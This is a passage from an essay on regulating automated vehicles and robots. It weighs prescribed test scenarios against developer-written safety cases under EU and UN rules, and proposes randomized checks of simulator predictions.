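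A future standard for legged robots could borrow the EU's approach to simulators. A laboratory could push a real robot at several forces and walking speeds, compare its falls with simulated ones, and accept simulated results only within the range it tested. The tests would need to be closely spaced, because Digit recovered from some impacts that were harder than ones that made it fall. Interpolating between tests is therefore much less safe for a robot's balance than for a car's stopping distance.

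### Prescribed scenarios or the developer's own case

The main argument for prescribed scenarios is that they let outsiders compare systems. If every car meets the same pedestrian at the same speed, a regulator can see which ones stop, and a developer cannot choose only the tests that suit its product. A small company also knows what it must achieve before spending money on a long approval process.

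The drawback of publishing test scenarios is that developers can train for them. A developer could train a policy on millions of versions of a published cut-in and improve it little at anything else. Such training is useful if the published range covers what happens on real roads, but the list will always omit something. The EU reduces this problem by letting the authority choose the test values. Developers then cannot prepare for one exact speed, but they can still concentrate on the listed types of scenario.

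A safety case can focus on the risks of a particular system. A developer whose cars rely heavily on lidar can examine reflections from standing water, while one that uses only cameras can examine glare. The developer also knows its software far better than a regulator writing a general list years earlier. The best reason for the UN's choice is that driving systems differ too much for one set of tests to find all their weaknesses.

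The developer chooses the claims, the measures and often the thresholds, and has a commercial interest in the conclusion. Outsiders cannot easily check the result. Under the EU rules, the manufacturer keeps its confidential safety analysis and lets the authority inspect it, sometimes only at the manufacturer's offices. The authority relies on spot checks. A persuasive argument with one false assumption could pass, especially if the reviewers have less experience with the simulator than the engineers who built it.

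The EU regulation combines both approaches, which is better than relying on either alone. It would be stronger if it also required authorities to test the simulator's predictions. Before a track session, the authority could choose 20 conditions at random from those the simulator is claimed to cover, and the manufacturer would submit a predicted range for each result. If the ranges are supposed to contain 95% of outcomes, about one result in 20 should fall outside. If the ranges were that accurate, four or more results would fall outside less than 2% of the time, so the authority would then have good reason to reject the claimed accuracy. The manufacturer could keep its software secret, and for a braking model the whole test might take a day.
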